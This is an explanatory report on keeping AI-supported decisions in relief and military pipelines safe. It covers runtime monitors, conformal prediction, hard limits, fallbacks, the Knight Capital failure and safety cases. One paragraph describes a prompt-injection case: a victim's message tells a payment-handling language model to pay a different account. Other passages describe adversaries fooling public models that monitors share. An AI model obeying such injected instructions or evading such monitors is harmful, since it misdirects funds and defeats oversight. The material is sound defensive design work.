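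Witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 argued that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-supported decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The Tornado case supports their argument, because the Patriot crew had a real choice but lacked the information and training to make it well.

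Some argue that people exercise control earlier, when they set the thresholds, rules and aims. +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel's AI-powered warfare* makes a version of this argument as a criticism, holding the people who chose how to use the systems responsible. Kahn and colleagues similarly see uncritical reliance on a decision aid as mainly a human failure, unless the organisation's procedures tell operators to follow the software without thinking. But an organisation can cause the same reliance without such a procedure if it gives reviewers far more recommendations than they can check, because they then have to accept most of the software's reasoning.

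War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* concedes that Western armed forces cannot keep their present standard of oversight while targeting at machine speed. It proposes that allied governments agree now on which judgements must stay human, and redesign oversight around them. Automated air defences offer a partial model, because they already act within parameters that people set beforehand. This approach suits defence against incoming missiles better than strikes on targets chosen from a database, which can usually wait. The Patriot criteria also show that a limit set in advance can be wrong, and that a crew with only a minute to act will struggle to discover the error.

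Much of this dispute is about something measurable, which is how often reviewers reject wrong recommendations and accept right ones. Approval gives people control to the extent that they do both. Suppose an audit finds that 10 percent of a system's recommendations are wrong, and the log shows that reviewers reject 1 percent. At best they catch one error in ten, and the software's output in effect determines the other nine decisions. If they reject 12 percent, and the audit confirms that most of those were errors, they are catching most of the system's errors and their approval gives them meaningful control.

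An audit of human review needs records of what each reviewer saw, how long the case stayed open and what later turned out to be true. It also needs a rule that slows the software down or brings more reviewers on duty when reviewers catch too few errors. If a commander overrides that rule to keep up the pace, the log should record the commander's name alongside the reviewer's.

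## Limiting the damage of wrong outputs: monitors, limits and fallbacks

Reviewers miss some errors, and an earthquake alert goes out before anyone can check it. A pipeline that acts that fast needs protections that work without a person, including one that blocks unsafe actions and one that caps the harm from any that get through.

### A simple component that can overrule a complex one

The simplex architecture pairs a complex component that nobody can fully verify with a simple one that engineers have verified, and adds a monitor that switches control between them. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first proposed it to try out new controllers on safety-critical equipment. It is a form of runtime assurance, which means checking a system's actions while it runs and changing the unsafe ones.

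Suppose a relief drone carries medicine across a flooded district. A learned planner chooses the route, and a simple backup program can only fly straight to the nearest landing site and land. Every ten seconds:

1. the planner proposes the next ten seconds of flight;
2. the monitor works out whether the drone could still reach a landing site afterwards;
3. if it could, the monitor passes the proposal on unchanged;
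4. if it couldn't, the backup program takes over and lands the drone.

If the drone uses at most 2 percent of its battery per kilometre, needs 5 percent to land and may use 1 percent before the next check, the planner keeps control as long as

*c* > 2*d* + 6,

where *c* is the battery charge in percent and *d* the distance to the nearest landing site in kilometres. At 6 kilometres the monitor switches when the charge falls to 18 percent.

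The monitor has to switch to the backup while the backup can still work. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit anything yet, but no action can prevent the crash. Similarly, a rule that only forbids an empty battery would not protect a drone that has 10 percent charge left but is too far from its landing site to reach it.

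The main advantage is that the agency can replace the planner every week without repeating the safety analysis, because the analysis covers only the monitor and the backup. The analysis still depends on those two having correct data. If the landing site flooded yesterday and the data don't show it, the backup will still land the drone there.

The best-known system of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, guards against failures by a human pilot, whose behavior nobody can verify. The US Air Force began installing it in 2014. In May 2016 it saved a student F-16 pilot who lost consciousness in a hard turn over Arizona. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system detected the coming crash, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

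The system's designers ranked their requirements as do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions, in that order. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to pilots' acceptance. One pilot said that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off, so a monitor that switches too early can end up providing no protection. To find out what would feel false, researchers had pilots dive at the ground and pull up when they became uncomfortable. They then set the system to act later than that, with less than 1.5 seconds to spare.

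Designing the switching rule is the key challenge in such a system, according to *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022). The backup can be hard to verify too. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) prove that checks during operation can replace advance proof that the backup is safe, and they demonstrate this in case studies with groups of robots and of F-16s. Hobbs and colleagues also advise designers to leave the architecture out and use a simple controller alone if it can do the whole job.

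### Recommendations that no simple rule can check

The drone's monitor works because distance and battery charge determine whether the drone is safe. Most decision aids have no simple rule like this for determining whether an output is right. If a model recommends searching a particular house, a monitor can check that the address exists, that a boat can get there before dark and that no other team has searched it. It can't check whether anyone is trapped inside. The agency needs the model because no simple rule can determine that.

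There may also be no safe backup action. A drone can land, but a rescue centre that stops sending boats leaves people on roofs.

Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, note that even "select a safe landing site" has no precise meaning until somebody specifies the context, the uncertainty and the assumptions about the surroundings. They propose separating a model's capability from its authority, so that a powerful model may suggest any action but a monitor determines which actions it may take. The monitor can remove the model from control entirely or reject single actions while the model keeps running. For decision aids, rejecting single actions is usually more practical because a rejected recommendation can go to a person.

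A monitor can enforce a rule reliably only if its data about the world is accurate. The database reportedly listed the school in Minab as a military site, so a monitor that used the same entry to enforce the rule "never strike a school" would have allowed the strike.

### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

Software can avoid some wrong outputs by detecting cases unlike anything in its training data and giving no answer for them. One common method uses the model to convert each picture into a list of numbers, then measures its distance from the nearest training pictures. An engineer might set the alarm threshold at a distance that 99 percent of ordinary pictures stay within. At 1,000 pictures an hour, the system would then send about ten ordinary ones to a person unnecessarily, along with whichever unusual ones it detects.

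A monitor that uses the model's learned features to detect unfamiliar inputs will not catch all of them. As the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) explains, a deep-learning model learns only the features it needs for its training task. One system that told bears from dogs turned out to rely on snow in the background. A damage model trained only on houses may not have learned to distinguish a greenhouse from a house. In that case, it would represent the two similarly, so the monitor could miss the greenhouse and the model would grade its missing panes as a wrecked roof.

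An agency can estimate the detector's miss rate by leaving some known types of building out of the training data and counting how many of those buildings the detector fails to flag. The estimate assumes that whatever is unfamiliar in the next disaster will resemble the types the agency chose to leave out, which nobody can check beforehand.

Checks on the operating conditions should avoid learned components where possible. A program can read a gauge's last report time or a drone's altitude directly. If a vision model has to judge whether there is fog, its mistakes can let the pipeline run when it shouldn't or stop it when it should be allowed to run.

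A pipeline can use calibrated confidence scores to decide which familiar cases to refer to a person. In the earlier rooftop example, flying to the wrong roof wasted 40 minutes of helicopter time, and a check took two minutes. If the check caught every error, it would be worthwhile whenever the model's chance of being wrong exceeded 2 / 40, or 5 percent, so the software could act without a check when its confidence was above 0.95. If the scores were uncalibrated, the right cut-off could be any score.

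### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction avoids relying on the scores as probabilities. It produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate. For a damage model with four grades and an error rate of 5 percent, it works like this:

1. Ground teams grade 500 buildings that the model did not train on. These are the calibration cases.
2. For each building, the software takes 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct grade. A high score means that the model was far off.
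3. It sorts the 500 scores and works out which one to use as the threshold: (500 + 1) × 0.95 = 475.95, which it rounds up to the 476th smallest. Suppose that score is 0.87.
4. For a new building, it keeps every grade that scores 0.87 or less, which means every grade with a probability of at least 0.13.

If the model gives a new building a 2 percent probability of no damage, 15 of minor damage, 58 of major damage and 25 of being destroyed, the set is "minor, major or destroyed". A search team that visits buildings in all three grades can go immediately, but a payment office that pays only for the two worst grades has to send someone to inspect the building first.

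If the new building is drawn from the same population as the other 500, its score is equally likely to take any of the 501 places in the sorted list. The set contains the correct grade if the score takes one of the first 476 places, and the chance of that is 476 / 501, or about 95 percent. This guarantee holds even if the model is poor, although a poor model will produce sets too large to be useful.

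The 95 percent is an average over all buildings. If 90 percent of them are undamaged, the sets could contain the true grade for 99 percent of the undamaged buildings but only 59 percent of the damaged ones (0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.59 = 0.95). Setting a separate threshold for each grade fixes this, provided there are enough calibration cases of each.

Errors can also concentrate where the software acts alone. If the overall error rate is 5 percent and all the errors fall among the 60 percent of buildings that get a single grade, the error rate for that group is 5 / 60, or more than 8 percent. The agency should therefore measure that group's error rate separately.

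Distribution shift, which is likely in a new disaster, voids the guarantee because the new building no longer comes from the same population as the other 500. In haze, the model may give the correct grade a low probability much more often. If 20 percent of the new scores exceed the threshold, 200 of every 1,000 sets will be wrong instead of 50, and the software will still report 95 percent. The National Academies note that calibration takes comparatively little data, but that the data must match the conditions in use as closely as possible. Ground teams may therefore be most useful at first if they grade 100 randomly chosen buildings. If 12 or more of the sets are wrong, the agency should stop relying on them, because that many errors would occur by chance less than once in 200 times if the guarantee still held.

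### Limits on what the software may do

A hard limit is a rule that a separate program enforces regardless of what the model recommends. *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, Young and colleagues, 2021), written for US national-security agencies, recommends basing such limits on outcomes the organisation has ruled out. Identifying these outcomes is easier than defining a good recommendation, but each limit also blocks some useful actions.

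| Limit | Relief example | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Rate | The software makes at most 2,000 payments an hour | A large flood takes longer to cover |
| Scale | It spends at most $200,000 before an officer approves more | The next district waits for the officer |
| Protected places | A drone drops no parcels within 30 metres of a schoolyard | Families sheltering in the school need another delivery |
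| Two independent sources | A helicopter diverts only if a picture and a phone call agree | If each source independently picks up 90 percent of real cases, the rule loses 19 percent of them |
| Expiring permission | The software may send boats on its own until 06:00 or for 20 trips | Boats stop if nobody renews the permission |

A protected place needs a margin for error around it. If the map could be off by 5 metres, the drone's position by 10 and the parcel's fall by 15, the 30-metre margin in the table just covers the total. The list protects only the places on it, so its entries need observation dates, like any other record.

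The two-source rule relies on provenance, so that the software does not count a picture and its caption as two sources.

Expiring permissions are the most useful limit when the communications link is unreliable, because the device stops when its permission runs out, even if an order to stop can't reach it. The permission should last for less time than it could take conditions to change dangerously, and the device needs a reliable clock.

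Language models that can call tools need narrower permissions than most software, because the text they read can change what they do. Suppose a model reads messages from flood victims, looks up households and starts payments. Someone could send a message telling it to pay a different account, and the model might do so. A rule against this in the model's instructions helps, but is not a hard limit, because the model may not follow it.

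The agency can instead build a payment tool that accepts only a household number from the register, always pays $50 and rejects a second payment for the same flood. The tool should hold the bank password, so the model never has it. It is safer still to have one model read the public's messages and fill in a fixed form, and have ordinary code decide whether to pay. The agency should also check permissions in combination, because a model that can read the confidential register and send email can leak the register, although each permission looks harmless alone.

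### Checks that fail together

Two checks are much better than one only if they fail on different cases. Suppose each misses 5 percent of wrong outputs. If the misses are independent, 0.25 percent of wrong outputs get past both checks (0.05 × 0.05). But suppose a fifth of each check's misses have a shared cause, such as an outdated map that both use. Then 1 percent of wrong outputs get past both because of the shared cause, and another 0.16 percent get past both for separate reasons (0.04 × 0.04). The total is about 1.2 percent, nearly five times as many as when the misses are independent.

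A third check with the same weakness would barely help, because the shared 1 percent would remain. Halving the shared causes would cut the joint misses to about 0.7 percent. An agency with money for one more safeguard should therefore spend it on a separate map before another model.

Running a second, identical copy of a program protects against a broken computer but repeats every mistake in the code. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating critical engineering work, cites experience from nuclear plants, where software faults are the main concern among failures that affect all copies at once, and the established defence is to use different designs. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) applies the same reasoning to learned components and recommends using different algorithms or sensors.

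Building a monitor on the same public model as the component it checks is more dangerous when there is an adversary, because one input could make both fail. Feldman, Dant and Massey (2019), in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems*, warn that most tasks have only a few leading models, many of them public, so an adversary can download one and look for inputs that fool it. Adapting the model with new training data changes only a small part of it, so the weakness would probably remain.

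Teams can test whether two checks fail independently by running both on 1,000 outputs known to be wrong. If each check misses 50 and their misses are independent, about two or three outputs should get past both. If 12 do, the checks share a weakness, and reading those 12 cases will often show what it is.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, the US stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because its software kept sending unintended orders. No machine learning was involved, but the case shows how much damage a pipeline can do when it acts faster than people can understand what it is doing. The facts come from the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying them.

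In the preceding days a technician had copied new code to only seven of Knight's eight servers. The eighth still held an old function, unused since 2003, and the new code reused the switch that turned that function on. The function had originally stopped when a customer's order was complete, but Knight had moved the code that counted completed shares and never retested the function. When the eighth server processed 212 customer orders that Knight had received before the market opened, it kept trading after the orders were complete. In about 45 minutes it made 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

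Knight had information that could have stopped this:

- Another part of its system recognised that the orders were complete, but didn't pass this on to the server.
- From about 8:01 that morning, 97 automatic emails mentioned the old function by name. Staff did not act on them, because Knight had not designed them as alerts.
- The account that collected the unwanted shares had a limit of $2 million, but no program enforced it.
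- Senior staff saw the positions growing on a monitoring screen. The screen didn't show the limits, and it lagged when trading was heavy.

Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, counting both shares it owned and shares it owed. Spread evenly over 45 minutes, that is nearly $2.5 million a second. The account would have passed its limit within the first second, so only software could have enforced the limit. Knight already had an automatic shutdown for some strategies of one trading group, but not for this router.

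Its staff tried to find the fault while the system stayed connected to the market. They had no procedure for such an incident. The order of work should have been the reverse, since a firm can look for a fault at leisure once the orders have stopped. The damage from a runaway pipeline is roughly

harm = actions per second × harm per action × seconds until they stop.

If the cash software makes ten wrong $50 payments a second, it loses $500 a second. It would lose $1.35 million if it were stopped after 45 minutes, but only $5,000 if it stopped automatically after ten seconds.

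That stop has to act at the last point before the money leaves, where it covers faults in every earlier step. A check there can compare what goes out with what came in. The SEC found that Knight had no such check. The limit should also count payments already on their way to the bank, unlike Knight's position limits, which ignored outstanding orders.

The duty officer also needs a manual stop control for faults that no automatic rule anticipates, and should be able to use it without asking permission or knowing what is wrong. The agency should rehearse using it at night with a relief officer on duty, and record how many dummy payments go out between the first alarm and the last transaction. The drill will show whether the officer can find the control and whether they fear being blamed for using it.

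When it announced the settlement, the SEC (2013) also criticised Knight for reviewing its safeguards mostly by listing its existing controls and confirming that they worked. An SEC official said that brokers must ask of each component "what would happen if the component malfunctions". Analysts ask similar questions about each command in a hazard analysis.

### Fallback states

An emergency still requires a response after the pipeline stops, so designers need to define a fallback state for each kind of failure before it happens. The table gives examples for a flood-rescue pipeline and for a unit that defends a base against missiles and drones.

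| Failure | Flood rescue | Air defence of a base |
|---|---|---|
| The link is down | Each valley's siren sounds when its own gauge passes the danger level | The unit fires only at objects that its own radar tracks towards the base, within rules that the commander set beforehand |
| The model's answer is late | At the deadline the software uses the gauge reading and marks the model's estimate as missing | At the deadline the crew gets the radar track without a label, and acts on its standing rules |
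| A check fails | Dispatchers stop using the model's list and send boats to callers, starting where the water is deepest | Automatic fire stops; the crew may still fire at a threat that it confirms by a second means |

Each of these entries specifies an action, because doing nothing can also harm people. If the flood model fails and the siren stays silent, campers may assume they are safe. A gauge rule that catches 80 percent of floods is worse than a model that catches 95 percent, but much better than no warning.

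For other systems, the right fallback is to switch off. The F-16's collision-avoidance system does not pull the jet up if a component it relies on has failed, because a wrong manoeuvre could fly the jet into the ground, and a conscious pilot can still steer.

Air defence has no fallback that is always safe. Holding fire when identification fails would have spared the Tornado in 2003, but failing to fire killed 28 people at Dhahran in 1991. The better choice depends on how many friendly aircraft and how many missiles the commander expects, so it can change from week to week. Feldman and colleagues describe how crews of US warships with the Aegis combat system handle this. Before each deployment, a board of officers and senior enlisted sailors reviews the mission and prepares packages of automatic behaviour that the captain can activate. Fallback states could go through the same review.

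A fallback must also cope with the workload. If a model fails and all 1,000 of its alerts an hour go to five reviewers who each check 60 an hour, the backlog will grow by 700 alerts an hour. The flood dispatchers in the table avoid this by taking callers in order of water depth, which needs no model and no long check.

A pipeline also needs a rule for when to leave the fallback. If a link drops every few minutes and the software leaves the fallback as soon as the link returns, the instructions will keep changing. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish such designs from latched ones, which stay in the fallback until a separate condition holds, such as ten minutes of steady contact or a decision by the duty officer. Latching is usually better for people who have to follow the instructions.

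In war, an opponent who learns what triggers a fallback may trigger it deliberately, for example by jamming the communications link. Commanders should therefore accept a fallback only if they could tolerate operating in it for days.

### Automated systems that react to each other

Testing one pipeline thoroughly does not show how it will interact with another. Horvitz and colleagues warn that AI systems developed and tested separately by different teams, including adversaries, can interact unpredictably. This possibility is worrying, although they cite no military case and evidence of a feedback loop between two opposing automated forces is hard to find.

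Suppose two governments each use software to adjust their patrols along a shared border. For each extra patrol it detects, one side's system adds 1.2, and the other's adds 1.1. Each response looks almost proportionate, but every full round multiplies the activity by 1.2 × 1.1 = 1.32, so after ten rounds it is 16 times as high. The governments have more than a week to notice and talk if a round takes a day, but only ten minutes if it takes a minute.

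If the two factors multiply to less than 1, the activity dies away instead. Neither side knows the other's factor, so neither can calculate the product, and testing its own system alone will not reveal the danger. Each side can still choose its own factor. If one side adds at most 0.8 patrols for each patrol it sees, the activity will not keep growing unless the other side adds more than 1.25.

Relief agencies can get into a milder loop. If two agencies' software systems both detect that a district is short of water, each agency may send enough for everyone. The next day both systems detect a surplus, and neither agency sends any. Agencies can prevent most of this by sharing their planned deliveries as well as their completed ones.

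Knight's orders show how one faulty system can change the data that others rely on. In 37 stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume while the price moved by more than 10 percent, and other investors bought and sold at those prices. As a shared safeguard for stock exchanges, US rules halt all trading when the market falls past set levels, but nobody can halt both sides when the systems belong to opposing armed forces.

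Feldman and colleagues expect competition to push people out of such decisions, first into supervision and finally into only operating a kill switch, unless a treaty prevents it. A force that limits its software's response may fear losing to one that doesn't. That fear is much weaker outside missile defence, so requiring a person to decide before forces move forward or strike a new area gives up little.

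A force can also test its system in simulation against a copy of that system. If activity grows, the system is amplifying its inputs, and designers should reduce its response. They can then make the copy more aggressive, step by step, to find out how strongly an opponent would have to react to start a feedback loop.

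## Testing the whole system and arguing that it is safe

Monitors, limits and fallback states can fail like any other part of a pipeline, and some may not run until a disaster happens. A team therefore has to test them together with the model, the links and the people. Because no set of tests covers everything, the team then has to explain to the owner of the decision why the results are good enough.

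### The order of tests

A county's building-damage pipeline could go through five kinds of test. The tests that take the least effort come first, so that a simple fault doesn't waste a 40-person exercise.

| Test | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Model on storms kept out of training | How often it grades buildings correctly in each of those storms | Whether the next storm resembles them |
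| Components under load | Whether each stage keeps its time limit with the largest batch on the hottest day | Whether the answers are right |
| Full pipeline with delayed, missing and corrupted data | Whether checks and fallback states work when testers trigger them | Faults that the testers didn't think of |
| Trials with real operators | How many errors people and software catch together | How tired people behave when lives depend on them |
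| Shadow operation | How the pipeline copes with live data | What would have happened if anyone had acted on the output |

For the model test, engineers should keep whole storms out of training rather than a random tenth of the buildings. Two houses on the same street appear in the same photographs under the same light, so training on one gives the model some information about the other. Testers can also change the background of the pictures, as the National Academies suggest. If digitally replacing the lawn changes a house's grade, the model is relying on something other than the house.

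Before testing the full pipeline, the testers should write down the correct response to each fault, because otherwise whatever the pipeline does tends to look reasonable afterwards. They can create faults by deleting the file of building outlines, delivering Tuesday's pictures on Wednesday, or cutting a message in half. A storm usually causes several faults at once, so the testers should also try faults in pairs. Twenty kinds of fault make 190 pairs, which is a lot to try, but the testers should separately test each pair with a common cause, such as a weak link and a long queue.

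Simulation makes such tests cheaper but can hide problems. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) warns that simulators often ignore sensor noise, such as stray reflections in laser measurements, and recommends testing on the real equipment where possible.

Trials with operators need planted errors, as does any measurement of human review. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a hospital that tries an eye-disease system for six months, while clinicians make every diagnosis and can override the system. For armed forces, CSET recommends that people who use decision aids in lethal operations pass an examination for their role, and that their units be certified regularly. This seems right, because a trial with one crew is weak evidence about another crew that has never seen the software fail.

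In shadow operation, the pipeline runs on live data and records its outputs, but nobody acts on them. It is hard to find out which outputs were right. Suppose search teams visit 300 houses picked by the county's current method, while the model flags 80 others. No team visits those 80, so the county doesn't know whether they are false alarms or homes of families it missed. Once the urgent work is over, the county should send a team to 20 of them, chosen at random.

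### What a clean record proves

Suppose a pipeline fails in a fraction *p* of cases and each trial is independent of the others. The chance that *n* trials all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on *p* is the value at which that chance drops to 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3 / *n*.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost −3. For a bound of 0.1 percent, the rule requires 3,000 trials without a failure, the same number as in the test of a stage's time limit. Each failure increases the number of trials required.

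| Failures seen | Upper bound | Trials needed for a bound of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 / *n* | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7 / *n* | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3 / *n* | 6,300 |
| 5 | 10.5 / *n* | 10,500 |

The team has to set the number of trials in advance, because the bound no longer holds if the team stops testing as soon as the results look good. The team also cannot repair a fault, remove that failure from the record and keep counting, because the repaired model is a new one and the old model's successes do not count as evidence for it.

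The bound applies to the average case, so it is weaker evidence about rare ones. If one building in 5,000 is a greenhouse, a random sample of 3,000 buildings has a 55 percent chance of containing none (0.9998³⁰⁰⁰). A model that gets every greenhouse wrong could therefore pass the test without an error. Testing each important condition separately addresses this problem, and 60 trials without an error in one condition give a bound of 5 percent on the error rate in that condition.

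Correlated cases do more damage than most teams expect. If errors within a storm tend to occur together, the effective number of trials is roughly

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*),

where *m* is the number of buildings per storm and *r* is the correlation between errors in the same storm. With 3,000 buildings from three storms and a correlation of only 0.05, the test is worth about 59 independent trials, and the bound rises from 0.1 percent to 5 percent. A clean record contains no errors from which to estimate *r*, so the team has to take it from an earlier model's mistakes.

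The 3 / *n* bound is nearly useless against an adversary. Someone who learns that blue tarpaulins raise the damage grade can spread one over a sound roof and claim money, and random trials contain almost no such roofs. A weakness that affects one picture in 1,000 by chance can affect every picture that an opponent prepares. On RobustBench, a standard test of image classifiers under deliberate attack, the best accuracy was still not much above 70 percent at the end of 2024, according to the National Academies. A pipeline with opponents therefore needs testers who try to defeat it. If they fail, that is weaker evidence than the 3 / *n* bound, because the result depends on their skill.

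### AMLAS and the wildfire detector

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. AMLAS, the method from the University of York, explains how to write one for a machine-learning component. Hawkins, Picardi and colleagues (2023), in *Creating a Safety Assurance Case for a Machine Learned Satellite-Based Wildfire Detection*, applied it to a model that would run on eight small satellites and send fire alerts to the ground. The method has six stages:

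1. *Scope.* The team works out which of the system's safety requirements depend on the model. The satellites had to locate each fire within 200 metres, find 95 percent of fires, limit false alarms and warn within three hours. The last of these depends mainly on orbits and radio links, so the model's safety case leaves it out.
2. *Requirements.* The team turns each requirement into something measurable. "Within 200 metres" became "less than 6 pixels outside the fire's edge", or 180 metres.
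3. *Data.* The team states what the data must contain and makes separate sets for training, internal testing and verification.
4. *Learning.* Engineers build several models, choose one and record their reasons.
5. *Verification.* Other people test the chosen model on data that its developers have never seen.
6. *Deployment.* The team connects the model to the rest of the system, tests it there, and sets up checks that its assumptions still hold in use.

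Each stage of AMLAS adds a part to the written safety argument. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applied AMLAS to a car's pedestrian-braking system, counts 34 documents and other pieces of evidence from the whole process. Murali (2026), a safety engineer at the defence company Thales, proposed aligning the assurance of naval camera systems with AMLAS in the talk *Evaluation of an assurance framework for naval electro-optic-based machine learning applications*. The talk also proposed requiring more evidence as people become less involved in approving each action.

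The wildfire model raised no false alarms on 1,000 image tiles in its developers' own test. By the 3 / *n* rule, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.3 percent per tile. The satellite takes a picture of about 1,400 tiles every five seconds, so at that rate nearly every picture would contain a false alarm, and the model would use up its monthly allowance of 52 in under five minutes. The true rate may have been far lower, but the test was too small to establish that.

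Verification then found a serious fault. People from another organisation chose pictures of forests, farms, cities, industrial areas and grassland, with varying fire sizes and cloud cover. The model failed on every urban picture, with many false detections in each. One possible cause is that the automatic labels in the developers' data sometimes marked intense heat in cities as fire. The internal test used labels from the same source, so it could have counted the same mistake as a correct answer. A safety case is meant to record such limits, and the researchers recorded cities as a place where nobody should use the model.

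Whether the model met its limit on false alarms in the final tests depended on how strictly its detections were judged. There was no reliable record of which fires were burning when the satellite pictures were taken, so the researchers judged the model's 921 detections by eye. They counted no false detections on a generous reading, 27 on a moderate one and 96 on a strict one. Only the strict count exceeds the limit of 52, by 85 percent, which the researchers describe as a marginal miss. They took that limit from an existing NASA service, which raises about 52 false alarms a month across the whole United States, and applied it to Oregon alone.

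AMLAS covers only the model and takes the system's safety requirements as given. If the analysts overlooked a hazard at the start, the system can be unsafe even if every later document is complete and correct. AMLAS is also designed mainly for models that learn from labelled examples before use, not for ones that keep learning.

### A short safety case for damage assessment

Here is a safety case for the county's pipeline, with invented results.

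*Claim.* Search teams that follow the ranked list will, on average, reach people in wrecked houses at least as soon as they would under the county's current method, and no street will wait more than 24 hours because of the list.

The operating conditions are that a hurricane caused the damage and the buildings are detached houses. A drone must have taken the pictures in daylight within the last 12 hours, with each pixel covering 5 centimetres or less. The building outlines must be within 2 metres of their true position. The model must be the version the county tested, and a specialist must have checked the list.

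| Evidence | Doubt that it leaves |
|---|---|
| A hazard analysis (STPA) lists 31 unsafe commands, each with a requirement | The analysts may have left somebody out of the diagram |
| The model met its accuracy target in all five storms kept out of training | Five storms are very few |
| The field laptop graded 10,000 buildings within 20 minutes in 300 runs out of 300 | All the runs used the same laptop |
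| The pipeline responded correctly to 40 planted faults out of 40 | The testers chose the faults |
| Six specialists caught 80 percent of planted errors | They knew it was an exercise |
| In one storm, shadow outputs agreed with what search teams found | The teams visited mostly houses that the old method had picked |
| Dispatchers send a team to every street within 24 hours, whatever its rank | The county may run out of teams |

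The accuracy test is one of the weakest items, although it looks like the strongest. If each storm counts as one test, five successes out of five leave a 95 percent upper bound of 45 percent on the chance that the system will miss the target in the next storm (0.55⁵ is about 0.05). The thousands of correctly graded houses don't lower that bound, because they come from only five storms.

The safety argument depends mostly on the 24-hour rule, because the rule limits the harm even when the model is wrong. A reviewer with only one afternoon should check whether the county has enough teams. If it has only half the teams it needs, the second part of the claim fails.

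A safety case can also mislead the people who write it. In 2006 an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because those involved assumed that a plane with a 30-year record was safe anyway. One defence is to pay somebody outside the project to argue that the claim of safety is false.

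### The gap between machine learning and safety engineering

The National Academies study describes a gap between machine learning and safety engineering. The best score it found on ImageNet, a well-known set of labelled photographs, was 97 percent correct, while a common target for safety-critical systems is one error in a billion.

The comparison is rougher than it looks. The 97 percent appears to count an answer as right if the correct label is among the model's five best guesses. The 2019 model that the study cites put the right label first only about 84 percent of the time. The target also has no unit, whereas aviation engineers normally state theirs per hour of flight. Correcting for these problems would not close the gap. Demonstrating a failure rate of one in a billion by the 3 / *n* rule would take three billion trials without a failure, or about 95 years at one trial a second.

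In theory, redundancy could close this gap. If six components were each right 97 percent of the time and failed independently, all six would be wrong together less than once in a billion cases (0.03⁶). Real systems fall well short of this because checks tend to share weaknesses. The study advises assuming that the component will fail and designing the rest of the system around that.

Machine-learning researchers and safety engineers also have different aims. In *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings*, Frueh (2025) reports Thomas Dietterich, a member of the study committee, as saying that machine-learning researchers have generally cared about average accuracy, while safety engineers care about the worst case. George Pappas, who chaired the committee, adds that machine-learning researchers want a model that works everywhere, whereas safety engineers restrict where a system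 may run so that they can vouch for it. The practice of writing down operating conditions comes from safety engineering.

Learned components are hard to verify partly because they have no written specification. Their training examples serve as the specification, and these are always incomplete. The National Academies therefore suggest starting from a catalogue of scenarios, each with its own accuracy target and data, so that training can't sacrifice accuracy on rare cases to improve it on common ones. A separate team should collect the verification data. Several teams could also write the requirements independently, since close agreement would suggest that the requirements are sound.

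That advice is good, but following it takes a lot of data. The wildfire team's list of land types, fire sizes, intensities, cloud cover, times of day and seasons gives 1,800 combinations within the operating conditions. Testing each with 60 pictures, enough for a bound of 5 percent, would take 108,000 pictures. Most teams will have to test the combinations where an error would do the most harm and exclude some of the others from use.

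The study focuses on physical systems such as cars, robots and power grids, and on what researchers knew at the end of 2024. It applies more directly to a delivery drone than to a ranked list of streets, which may not need an error rate nearly as low as one in a billion.

### What armed forces and relief bodies require

The United States has the most detailed published rules on testing military AI. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) offers guidance on developmental testing, which happens while engineers are still building a system. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) assigns responsibilities and sets procedures for operational testing, in which ordinary troops use the system in realistic conditions, and for live-fire testing, which examines how weapons perform and how well systems survive attack.

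The department's web page *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* describes the necessary methods and tools as "still emerging". A guidebook on autonomous systems hosted by DAU (2025), the Pentagon's acquisition university, names vague, inconsistent or untestable requirements as common problems. It also notes that when a system acts without human control, responsibility for safety shifts from the user to the designer, developer and tester.

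Newer policy, by contrast, allows less testing. War on the Rocks' *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* reports that the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 created a board that can waive testing requirements not written into law, and required the armed forces to adopt leading commercial models within 30 days of release. The manual is department policy, so the board can presumably waive the manual's procedures. Running 3,000 trials in 30 days would take 100 a day, weekends included, with no time left to analyse the results, and the next version of the model would need another 3,000 trials.

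The United Kingdom relies more on written argument. The York researchers take their definition of a safety case from the Ministry of Defence's Defence Standard 00-56, which Hawkins and colleagues cite among the standards that require safety cases for software. A ministry directive of November 2024, JSP 936, adds rules specific to AI. The British approach has the advantage of exposing assumptions, while the American one has the system tested by people who did not build it. A programme would do well to use both, because a crew can find in an hour a fault that the argument overlooked, but can't be expected to find one that appears once in 10,000 cases.

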